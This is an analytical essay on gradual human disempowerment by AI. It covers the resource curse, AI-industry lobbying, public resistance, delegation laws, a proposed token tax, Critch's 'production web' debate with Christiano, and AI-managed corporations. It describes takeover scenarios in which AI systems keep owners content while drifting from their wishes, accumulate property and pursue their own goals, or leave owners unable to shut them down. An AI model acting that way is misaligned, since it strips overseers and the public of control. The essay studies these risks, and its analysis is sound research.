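Existing democracies seem fairly safe from the resource curse. Caselli and Tesei found that resource windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. Moderately entrenched autocracies became more autocratic, and deeply entrenched ones hardly changed. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, show that researchers use "resource curse" for several different claims. Studies that find a curse mostly find that oil helps autocrats keep power. The worry about AI is that democracies will stop serving citizens whose taxes they no longer need, and the history of oil offers much less support for that.

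But no oil-rich democracy has stopped depending on its people altogether. Norway still gets about 70% of its government revenue from sources other than oil, its companies need workers, and its army needs recruits. AI could weaken all these forms of dependence at once.

The comparison with oil may also exaggerate the danger. An oil field can stay valuable for decades, whereas an AI model loses value when a competitor sells a better or cheaper one. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gain goes to customers, and there may be little rent to fund a government.

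### How profits influence politics

Companies can use their profits to block rules long before the state stops needing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both laws and public attitudes. An industry may work harder than the public to influence a rule, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a rule would cost AI companies $10 billion and benefit 100 million households by $200 each, or $20 billion in total. If the companies can lower the rule's chances by 5 percentage points for $100 million, they gain an expected $500 million from the spending. Each household loses an expected $10, which gives it little reason to spend an evening reading about the rule.

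AI companies and their investors are now putting tens of millions of dollars into American elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

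Some companies spend money to support regulation. A company may do this because it thinks AI is dangerous, or because its competitors would find the rules harder to follow. But the policies Anthropic named were transparency from AI developers, controls on chip exports, and protection against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. None would limit how much authority firms delegate to AI. A company that sells AI agents has little commercial reason to want such a limit, so voters who want one may find no rich ally on either side of the debate over regulation.

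Technology companies don't always get the policies they want. Several large ones supported a proposal to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. President Trump returned to the idea in December, when he used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Politicians may also neglect gradual problems without lobbying. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments spend their money and expertise on visible crises until they no longer have the staff to deal with slow ones. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have better ways to contest AI's decisions. These dates are weak evidence because they aren't based on data from real governments.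 The basic concern is easier to accept, since a factory explosion leads to a public inquiry but nobody holds one when a claims department shrinks because the company stops replacing people who leave.

### Will people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each loss of human influence makes the next one more likely. Jedlička thinks they treat society as passive, and he argues that some changes would make further losses less likely. Layoffs could anger voters, who could elect new politicians, and those politicians could restrict AI.

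Jedlička has good historical reason to expect conflict. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Later, political movements inspired by Marx's predictions tried to bring about the struggle he foresaw between workers and capitalists. Warnings about AI could also change the future, and might prevent what they predict. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when people cause a sudden break in social life because they expect very advanced AI, perhaps before it exists.

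He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI, and the United States regulates less. Kulveit and colleagues describe global and permanent disempowerment, but some countries might restrict delegation to AI while others don't. Displaced workers may also organise more effectively than the Luddites did, because many will be highly skilled professionals. But Jedlička expects AI to gain loyal defenders among people whose jobs depend on it or who are attached to AI companions.

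Part of this criticism goes too far, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that an AI-equipped police force could make protest ineffective. But this shows only that resistance might fail. Jedlička is right that they say little about the conditions in which it would succeed.

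The timing of resistance could be decisive. Suppose people's anger grows with d, the share of jobs that AI has taken, while their power to disrupt the economy by striking falls with the share that remains, 1 − d. If the pressure they can apply is d × (1 − d), it is 0.09 when AI has taken 10% of jobs, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. In this invented model, people are much angrier at 90% than at 10% but can apply no more pressure. People who wait until everyone can see the harm will therefore have lost much of their power to strike, though a democracy could still act late because votes don't lose their force in the same way.

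Some workers have already used that power. Jedlička points to the creative industries, where American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. In 2025, video-game performers ended a strike that had lasted almost a year after winning the right to consent to digital copies of their voices and bodies. These successes support Jedlička's case that people will resist, but they also fit the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, because the studios still needed the strikers.

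Polls show widespread unease about AI. The Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, a majority of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But people worried about AI may still use it at work and vote based on other issues.

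Local campaigns against data centres have had a more direct effect. Data Center Watch, which tracks them, counted $98 billion of American projects delayed or cancelled amid local opposition in the second quarter of 2025. Residents often object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use. The campaigns may slow delegation to AI a little by making computing scarcer, but a bank that wants to automate its lending can rent computing elsewhere.

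Jedlička doesn't predict who would win such conflicts. He allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may end up stronger. The result would also depend on what people demanded. Residents who won cheaper electricity, or workers who won compensation for lost jobs, would have no more say over what AI decides than before.

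### What current laws limit

Most of the recent rules on AI deal with dangerous systems and serious incidents. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois requires audits of AI developers. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. All these rules concern the safety of AI systems, not how much people let those systems decide, so a company could follow them all and still replace every claims handler with AI.

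Other laws do limit delegation:

| Law | What it restricts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, since 2018 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | Allows them with consent or where a contract requires them, if the person can ask for human review |
| California health insurance law, since January 2025 | Denying care as medically unnecessary on an AI system's judgement alone | The doctor who decides may rely on the AI's recommendation |
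| Illinois therapy law, since August 2025 | Using AI to conduct therapy or make treatment decisions | Covers one profession |
| California employment law, September 2026 | Firing decisions by AI alone | AI can still help to choose whom to fire |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Using AI without effective human oversight in areas such as hiring and lending | Start in December 2027 at the earliest |

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI shortly before they were due to apply in August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

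These laws can put a person in charge of a decision without making her think about it. If a manager has to approve every dismissal and an AI system gives her 50 names to review in an hour, she has 72 seconds for each. Lawmakers could require a minimum time for each case, or make companies record how often managers reject the AI's recommendation. Both rules would raise companies' costs and give them a reason to lobby against the rules.

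The car insurer that settles ordinary claims by AI could probably satisfy EU data protection law, because its customers can appeal to a human handler. It also wouldn't fall under the high-risk rules on insurance, which cover pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not car claims. Laws of this kind protect individuals from unfair decisions, but they do much less to preserve the influence that claims handlers had as a group when the company couldn't operate without them.

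Even so, lawmakers passed these limits although the affected companies were free to lobby against them. Governments can evidently restrict profitable delegation when voters understand who might suffer, such as patients whose insurer denies them treatment.

### Would a token tax help?

A government could also tax AI instead of prohibiting particular uses. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax, a surcharge on the text that a commercial AI model processes. At a 10% rate, an AI company that bills a customer $100 for tokens would owe the government $10. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so Argentina could collect the tax even if the model ran in an American data centre. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

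Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they come to depend on AI revenue and lose their reason to look after citizens. They cite oil states as an example, but they exaggerate by including Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty. They also suggest that the tax should take effect only once AI brings very large profits or transforms economic growth. This delay would give companies years to lobby for the tax's repeal.

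The tax would apply only to final consumption. Someone who pays for a chatbot to use at home would bear the tax, but a business that buys AI to serve its customers would not. This exemption avoids discouraging companies from investing in AI. It would also let an insurer replace its claims handlers with AI and pay no token tax on the system that settles claims. Irwin and colleagues say taxes on automation can remove employers' tax incentive to choose AI over people, but a tax with this exemption can't. The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derived from lost sales would directly target the insurer's decision to replace its claims handlers.

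Collecting the tax could be difficult, because AI companies would gain by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the reported number against its own records. If it couldn't verify the number, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model. Auditors would inspect the AI company's systems only as a last resort, but for now they would have to start there, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the easier checks.

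Some AI companies also run their own data centres, so they would be checking their own tax returns. A business that runs a freely available model on its own computers buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such businesses.

They also consider whether the tax would drive AI companies abroad. Studies have found that innovative firms respond to high taxes, but a company gains less by moving if it owes the tax wherever its customers live. Powerful countries could retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one alone. They accept that the tax would be expensive to administer, but expect this cost to be small compared with the revenue governments would lose to automation. They don't estimate either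 amount.

Taxing computing power would be easier to enforce. Irwin and colleagues object that if a model could write the same website with half the computing power, its owner would pay half the tax even though the model replaced just as much human work. Their own proposed tax has a similar weakness because it is a percentage of the customer's bill. If cheaper computing halves the price of tokens, it halves the tax too.

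A tax on AI could also worsen the problem Drago and Laine describe, by giving governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. The exemption for businesses makes this less likely. A tax on what people buy for themselves raises money only while they have money to spend, so a government that relied on it would have a reason to keep its citizens prosperous, though not to keep them in work or in charge of decisions.

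## Would owning aligned AI keep people in charge?

People could also protect themselves by owning the AI. A household with shares in AI companies can live on the dividends, without wages or public payments. It could also keep its influence if AI systems were intent-aligned, meaning that they tried to do what their owners or users wanted. Humanity might direct a fully automated economy as a rich family directs its servants, without doing the work itself. If so, Kulveit and colleagues are wrong to think that obedient AI systems would not be enough to keep people in charge.

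### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how such an economy could slip away from its owners. Critch, an AI researcher, calls the result a "production web". His story goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff as well, and they let it do almost all of their work.
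2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so they automate too.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with robot factories that can build almost anything, no longer need supplies from anyone else. They retire their human workers on generous terms.
4. People enjoy a wealth of cheap goods. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail.
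5. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. Nobody can make a legal case against the firms, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
6. People finally agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

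No single firm or person causes the disaster. Critch also tells the story with different details, but it ends the same way each time. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the firms' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

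Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. He gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan.

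Competition keeps the production web going in a similar way. If one firm restores its human managers, its customers move to faster rivals and the economy continues to automate. Critch doesn't see the process as an agent with its own aims, and he considers some of these processes useful. He recommends building AI systems that strongly prefer not to sideline people, and also reducing the competitive pressure on all firms together.

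### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story doesn't explain how shareholders lose their companies. A firm with aligned AI would automate just as fully, trade with the same partners and produce just as efficiently. Competition forces it to produce efficiently but doesn't determine what its owners do with the proceeds. They could reinvest nearly everything while the firm needed to grow, then spend the gains as they wished.

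If farmland became scarce, these owners would want food, and their AI systems would work as hard to secure it as they had worked to build factories. An aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell the board and look for an agreement with other firms. A firm that lets its shareholders starve so that it can produce more isn't doing what they want, so Christiano concluded that the story involves a failure of alignment, which better alignment would prevent.

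Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. An AI system with a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right has practically no chance of getting all of a million independent decisions right. But the mistakes are dangerous only if they accumulate, and an owner who notices a bad decision can often reverse it.

His second answer explains why owners might stop noticing. The AI chief executive follows its instructions throughout. At first it meets the board regularly to find out what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but no board wants to be the only one that does, and competition law may forbid boards from agreeing to do so together.

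Christiano called this a central example of misalignment, because the AI keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want. Critch would call the same system highly but imperfectly aligned, so part of the disagreement is about words.

Critch also suggested that the parts of rival economies focused only on production would cooperate and overwhelm everyone else. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business, and one that sold them would make money for its owners, as it should. Critch gave the example of two automated monopolies agreeing to charge each other less, but firms loyal to their shareholders could make the same deal.

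### What loyalty costs

Critch and Christiano disagree about how much growth a company gives up if it keeps serving its owners. Christiano thinks a company with aligned AI would give up very little, because it can follow its owners' wishes about how to use its wealth without asking them about every deal. Critch thinks firms will compete on speed, so a company that consults its owners will give up a lot of growth, and that firms and governments are not on course to agree on a slower pace.

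A simple calculation shows why the size of this cost matters. Suppose loyalty to its owners lowers a company's growth rate by a fraction d, while the rest of the economy grows at full speed. By the time the economy has grown G-fold, the company's share of it has shrunk to

G^(−d)

of what it was. The table assumes that the economy grows 10,000-fold.

| Reduction in growth rate | Share that the company keeps | Growth of the company itself |
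|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 9,100-fold |
| 4% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 20% | 16% | 1,600-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |

Christiano gave a similar example of a person who saves 95% of her income when the average is 99%. He estimated that she would lose about half her share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Her wealth would grow about 4% more slowly than average, so by this formula she would lose only 31% of her share, which supports his point even better. But if human supervision slowed a company's growth by a fifth or a half, loyal companies would become a minor part of the economy.

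Neither Critch nor Christiano measured how much work this takes. One commenter suggested that which account fits better depends on how hard it is to check an AI system. If a small team could do it in a few days, owners who skip the check have chosen speed over control, as in Critch's account. If the check took a significant share of the time and effort that went into training the system, it would make more sense to call the system misaligned, as Christiano did.

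Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that governments would stop the process. He expected aligned AI advisers to tell leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. He also thought the United States, its allies and China were few enough to make a deal and strong enough to enforce it. His argument is strongest when the danger threatens the leaders themselves. A president would feel much less urgency if advisers reported that insurance staff were losing their say over claims.

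Christiano's reply is convincing against the end of Critch's story, in which people run out of oxygen, because no owner would want that. It's less reassuring about the earlier steps, because board members might be delighted with a company that replaced all its staff and paid large dividends. The AI would then have done exactly what its owners wanted.

### Who owns the companies?

People without shares gain no influence from an AI system that obeys shareholders. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell describes American inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The coefficient would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the shares equally and everyone else owned none.

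About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no stock in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own home. An ordinary house near Kansas City doesn't help produce AI, so Trammell doesn't expect automation to raise its value much. Young AI companies often stay private, which keeps most small investors out. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

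If AI did all the work, income would go to whoever owned the capital. Trammell thinks the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 without redistribution, even if everyone saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that the distribution of wealth would then freeze. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate, and nobody could catch up by working or founding a company. Trammell expects the gap to widen instead, because rich people save more of their income and can buy into private companies.

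### Would people's work still be worth something?

People who own nothing could live well if employers still needed them. According to Trammell, labour and capital have mostly complemented each other in the past. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated hammers, they earned less from each one and wages rose. If human labour still limits the production of some important goods, labour's share of income could increase. Once robots can do everything, this market correction stops, and almost all income goes to the robots' owners.

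Economists can represent different degrees of substitution with one formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital (including AI), and L is human labour. A negative ρ means capital and labour complement each other strongly, and a positive ρ means one can easily replace the other. In the table, labour stays at 1 while capital grows from 1 to 100.

| | At the start | Complements (ρ = −1) | Substitutes (ρ = ½) |
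|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Wages | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.75 |
| Owners' income | 0.50 | 0.02 | 27.50 |
| Workers' share of income | 50% | 99% | 9% |

Workers earn most in the last column, where their share falls to 9%. They could therefore become richer and less important at the same time. They could also become poorer if AI added to the supply of labour while the supply of land and buildings stayed the same.

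Comparative advantage gives a more general reason to expect that people will find work. AI could be better than people at everything and still be scarce, because it needs chips and electricity. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or make 10 care visits in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or make 1 visit. There are 1,000 hours of AI time and 1,000 hours of human time available, and 1,000 visits to make. If AI made the visits, it would spend 100 hours on them and produce 90,000 designs in the other 900. People would add 1,000 designs, for a total of 91,000. If people made the visits instead, AI could produce 100,000 designs, which is 9,000 more, even though AI is ten times faster than people at visits.

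But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Nobody will pay a person more for a visit than AI would charge for an equally good one. The AI system needs six minutes for a visit, so if an hour of its time costs $50, the person can earn at most $5 per visit. If the AI's price falls to $1 an hour, she can earn at most 10 cents per visit.

Cheap AI would also lower the price of much of what she buys, though not of land or other things in fixed supply. Some customers may pay extra for a human visitor. If demand for AI grows faster than the supply of chips and electricity, AI could stay expensive for a long time, which would protect her wage. Her bargaining power also depends on whether customers prefer a human and how much AI costs. If an AI system could replace her for 10 cents a visit, a strike would cost her employer almost nothing.

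### Can owners keep control of what they own?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) thinks even people who own everything at the start would probably lose their dominance. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the new factories and railways needed enormous investment. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, even in many countries that had no political revolution.

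He gives several reasons. Factories earned more than farmland, and landowners were slow to invest in them. They couldn't invest in every new business, because many successful founders started with a small loan and reinvested their own profits. Today's index funds similarly miss most start-ups. Landlords also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they charged too little rent and industrialists kept the difference.

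New owners therefore keep part of each round of growth. If they keep a fraction d of it and reinvest it at the same rate, the original owners' share shrinks to G^(−d) after the economy grows G-fold, the same formula as before. Beren thinks incumbents probably receive less than half of new value today. If AI systems kept half and the economy grew 10,000-fold, humanity would own 1% of it but be 100 times as rich as at the start. He accepts that people may live far better than they do now while this happens.

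It matters whether the new owners are human. When an heir loses ground to a human founder, humanity as a whole loses nothing. Beren worries about AI agents that build up capital, which existing law doesn't recognise as theirs. He sees little commercial reason to create such agents, since companies prefer AI that follows instructions. But he thinks they could arise by mistake, hostile people could create them, or companies could slowly give their systems more freedom. He would forbid AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people.

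According to one reply to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the version on the forum LessWrong, the argument holds only if alignment fails or makes AI uncompetitive. If alignment is strong and competitive, people would have their own AI founders and managers, as though aristocrats who held a certain share of capital in 1800 had also had that share of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. This is close to Christiano's reply to Critch, and it answers most of the historical objections, because an aligned AI system would find the new investments and give its owner the profits.

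Owners may still exercise little control. Someone with $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion loses $100 if a bad decision destroys 1% of its value, so she has no reason to spend a week studying the company's plans. Beren notes that managers already know far more than investors, and expects the gap to widen when AI runs the company. An AI adviser could read the accounts and vote on her behalf. But she would have to trust the adviser, because she couldn't follow the business herself.

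Her instructions to the adviser also matter. If she tells it to maximise her returns, it will vote to replace the company's claims handlers with AI, and so will every other shareholder's adviser. As a citizen she might prefer an economy that still needs people, but her vote in one company can't bring that about. Her AI can be perfectly aligned with her instructions and still contribute to a result she dislikes.

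### Property without other leverage

Shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights. One LessWrong reader objected to Beren that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others gave counterexamples, including the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphate, and countries where conquest, revolution or land reform destroyed old fortunes. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 or 4 million nobles in a population of 170 to 190 million, and the families that lost everything are easy to overlook today. Nobody in the discussion had figures for how the typical aristocrat fared.

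The British case suggests that property can outlast political power under stable laws, but not that it would survive if its owners became useless to everyone who could take it. A British duke in 1900 lived among people who owned houses and businesses and so had reason to defend the law that protected his estate. Ordinary shareholders would have no such allies if AI systems or a few rulers controlled the police and didn't need other people's property rights.

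Trammell answers that people can have power without being necessary for production, if they can do enough damage to demand a say. He observes that AI may spread destructive abilities widely, and compares preserving popular power to exercise. When physical work disappeared, people who wanted to stay fit started going to the gym. Society might likewise have to design a new source of leverage to replace labour. This would be hard to do, because a government would have good reasons to stop citizens from acquiring dangerous weapons, and an AI-equipped police force would make that easier.

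### Companies run by AI

The law could also make it easier for AI systems to hold wealth. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own but AI systems would manage. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. This would be a substantial change in places such as Delaware, where company law requires directors to be human.

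A-corps are meant to make AI accountable. When dozens of copies of several AI models cause harm together, a court may be unable to tell which one did it or who was responsible. Every action of an A-corp would carry a digital certificate traceable to a registered human owner. The company would also have assets to lose, so its AI managers would have a reason to obey the law. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps.

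They expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money and the survivors to pursue much the same goals as their AI managers. An owner could withdraw all the assets as dividends and close the company. But if the company was doing well, he might prefer to let the managers use some of its assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. This would be a legal form of the loss Beren describes. If AI managers received 5% of growth and reinvested it, human owners would hold 63% of the assets after 10,000-fold growth. If the managers received 20%, the owners would hold 16%.

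In response to the worry that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues argue that without A-corps, a few AI companies may well collect the gains from automation. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to displaced workers or to everyone. Such a tax might do less harm than one on human work, because AI systems may not want leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only after they had proved trustworthy, or require varied training methods so that AI systems didn't all share the same goals.

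The comparison is fair, and a public register of owners would make AI-run businesses easier to tax, sue and dissolve. But the answer relies on elections just when Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken, once the state gets its revenue from AI rather than from workers. The register also wouldn't bring people back into decisions. The car insurer could become an A-corp, pay all its taxes and settle every claim without a human director or claims handler.

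### Who would be in charge?

The debate over ownership mixes three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Whose wishes AI carries out | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control to AI | Nobody's | Firms give up supervision for speed, or AI systems accumulate property and pursue their own goals |
| Most people lose control to a few owners | Those of a small group | AI obeys its owners, but few people own it and the rest have no leverage |
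| Neither | Those of many people | AI obeys, ownership is broad, and voters can still enforce their decisions |

Better alignment makes the first outcome less likely. It doesn't determine which of the other two happens, but it could make rule by a few owners more likely, because someone who wanted to manage without other people's cooperation would need AI that obeys.

Some people wouldn't mind the first outcome if it came peacefully. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the comparison with the aristocracy to suggest that people and AI systems could share power and both benefit. A reader on LessWrong argued that many aristocrats gained from industry as individuals and came to care more about other people's welfare than about the dominance of their class. Another replied that people who changed their values to suit whoever won could approve of any takeover, and that the AI systems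 in charge might not care about people in return. The aristocrats' successors were also human, with similar needs, whereas AI systems might have very different ones.

The second outcome needn't involve poverty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, giving 1% of it to people abroad could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. The recipients would be rich by today's standards but would have no way to insist on the payment. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a related risk, unlikely but very serious, that human-level AI could concentrate the world economy so strongly that democratic institutions break.

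Trammell thinks a democracy could prevent such concentration with a steeply progressive tax on capital. Redistribution might become easier, because the state would no longer have to reward hard work. He prefers to redistribute capital itself rather than only the income from it, since that would also spread power. He suggests heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. A tax on capital would slow growth, and owners could escape it by investing in other countries. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to hold twice as much there as in the country he is avoiding. If full automation raised returns to 100% a year, for example, he could do it within a year. Governments would therefore have to agree on the tax, even though each could gain by staying out.

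## What does this imply for where AI safety effort should go?

Alignment doesn't settle whether AI ends up serving many people or a few owners, so people who want to reduce AI's risks have to decide how much effort to put into alignment and how much into keeping people in charge by other means. Shlegeris's argument that industry will do much of the safety work in a slow takeoff is not enough reason to leave slow takeoffs to industry, because some of the problems they bring attract far more work than others. A company that sells chatbots will pay engineers to stop the chatbots inventing refund policies, but no company has a similar reason to preserve claims handlers' say over who gets paid. Firms fix self-correcting problems without being asked, and governments can make them fix market failures, but no group has an obvious reason to fund work on efficient losses.

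### What industry pays for

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten fields of AI research out of 10 for helpfulness and neglect. He calls the scores entirely subjective. A field scores high on helpfulness if he thought further progress in it would help prevent AI risks as serious as human extinction, no matter who uses the results. He based neglect on how far a field's technical progress fell short of what he thought it needed, so even a popular field can score high.

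| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness (coping with changed conditions) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent learning (AI systems that learn by dealing with one another) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decisions and agency) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
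| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (making AI's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The three fields Critch expected to be least neglected by 2030 are also the three he considered least helpful. Companies can't sell AI products that fail whenever conditions change, so they pay for robustness. Advertisers have long paid for preference learning because it helps them predict what people will click on. His forecast for preference learning looks right so far, since AI developers now often train chatbots on people's ratings.

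Useful work can also be profitable. Interpretability shares the highest score for helpfulness, but Critch expected its neglect score to fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030, because developers who understand their systems can improve them faster. Agent foundations stays neglected but scores only 3 for helpfulness. Neglect by companies is therefore not enough reason to choose a field.

Critch expected side effects to remain somewhat neglected because courts find it easier to punish a harm that one party caused than one that arises from many parties' actions together. Workers' loss of bargaining power is a harm of the second kind, because it comes from thousands of firms' separate decisions.

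In 2020, Critch also complained that a technology company could build dangerous AI in private with almost no public rules, while a drug company needed permission to develop a virus and had to let outsiders check its precautions. Legislators have since begun to narrow this gap, for example through the audits Illinois requires.

None of the ten fields in Critch's survey deals directly with the bargaining power of workers or citizens. Critch comes closest when he warns that AI systems trained to cooperate with one another might exclude people and gradually replace them. The survey supports the claim that neglect varies widely between fields, but it doesn't score gradual disempowerment.

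### Does alignment research speed up delegation?

Critch thought alignment research was generally unhelpful for preventing extinction, although researchers could learn a lot from it. Companies release powerful AI sooner when they can get it to do what users want, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties.

Critch made a similar argument about robustness research, which he expected mostly to help companies release more AI systems sooner. Christiano replied in the comments on Critch's survey that this argument seems to assume companies release a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. Suppose a company will launch a delivery robot when it completes 99% of trips safely. Research that achieves this in 2027 instead of 2029 brings the launch forward, but the robot is no safer when it launches. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities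 together. For example, a company might score a robot for reliability and speed, and launch it when the two scores total 150. It might then launch a robot that scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. If research raises the reliability score to 90, the company can launch with a speed score of 60, so customers get a safer, slower robot.

Critch confirmed that he more or less assumed a fixed level, because he thinks reliability is the main factor in real decisions to release a product. The hypothetical company that dropped its reviewers once AI's error rate fell below 0.8% behaved similarly. But developers keep improving systems after release, so research can still reduce errors even if it leads to an earlier launch.

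Christiano defended alignment research on the grounds that if developers can't control what their AI systems try to do, very capable systems may do things that nobody wants. He added that aligned AI could also help people draft and negotiate agreements. Critch answered that giving every person or firm a loyal AI system strengthens all of them at once, which doesn't automatically make society safer. He wants AI systems whose structure lets other people see what they are doing and whether it is fair.

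David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that aligned AI is the biggest reason for hope, since it could warn people about bad outcomes and help them control their governments. But he said this might not be enough, because people can foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate, as before a world war, and governments may refuse to let citizens use AI that would help them organise an effective protest. So alignment research looks necessary for the hopeful outcome, and the value of doing more depends on how much work already goes into it compared with coordination and rights.

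### The value of one more unit of work

An invented example shows how much neglect can matter. A visible product problem, such as chatbots that give false information, receives 1,000 units of work. The loss of workers' bargaining power receives 2. The two problems are equally important and equally tractable, meaning that the same proportional increase in work achieves the same amount on each. Returns are logarithmic, so n units of work achieve

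V = ln(n)

and a small addition is worth 1/n per unit. Going from 1 unit to 10 achieves as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At the margin, work on bargaining power is worth 1/2 per unit and work on the product is worth 1/1,000, so the first is worth 500 times as much. (A whole extra unit is worth about 406 times as much, because returns fall as the total rises from 2 to 3.) The product problem would be the better choice only if bargaining power were more than 500 times less tractable.

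That is a large margin, but the example leaves out the people who profit from delegation. Companies would probably adopt a cheap way to stop chatbots lying, but insurers would probably resist a way to keep claims handlers in charge, and their resistance lowers the problem's tractability. The table shows the effect of this and two other changes, each made separately to the original example.

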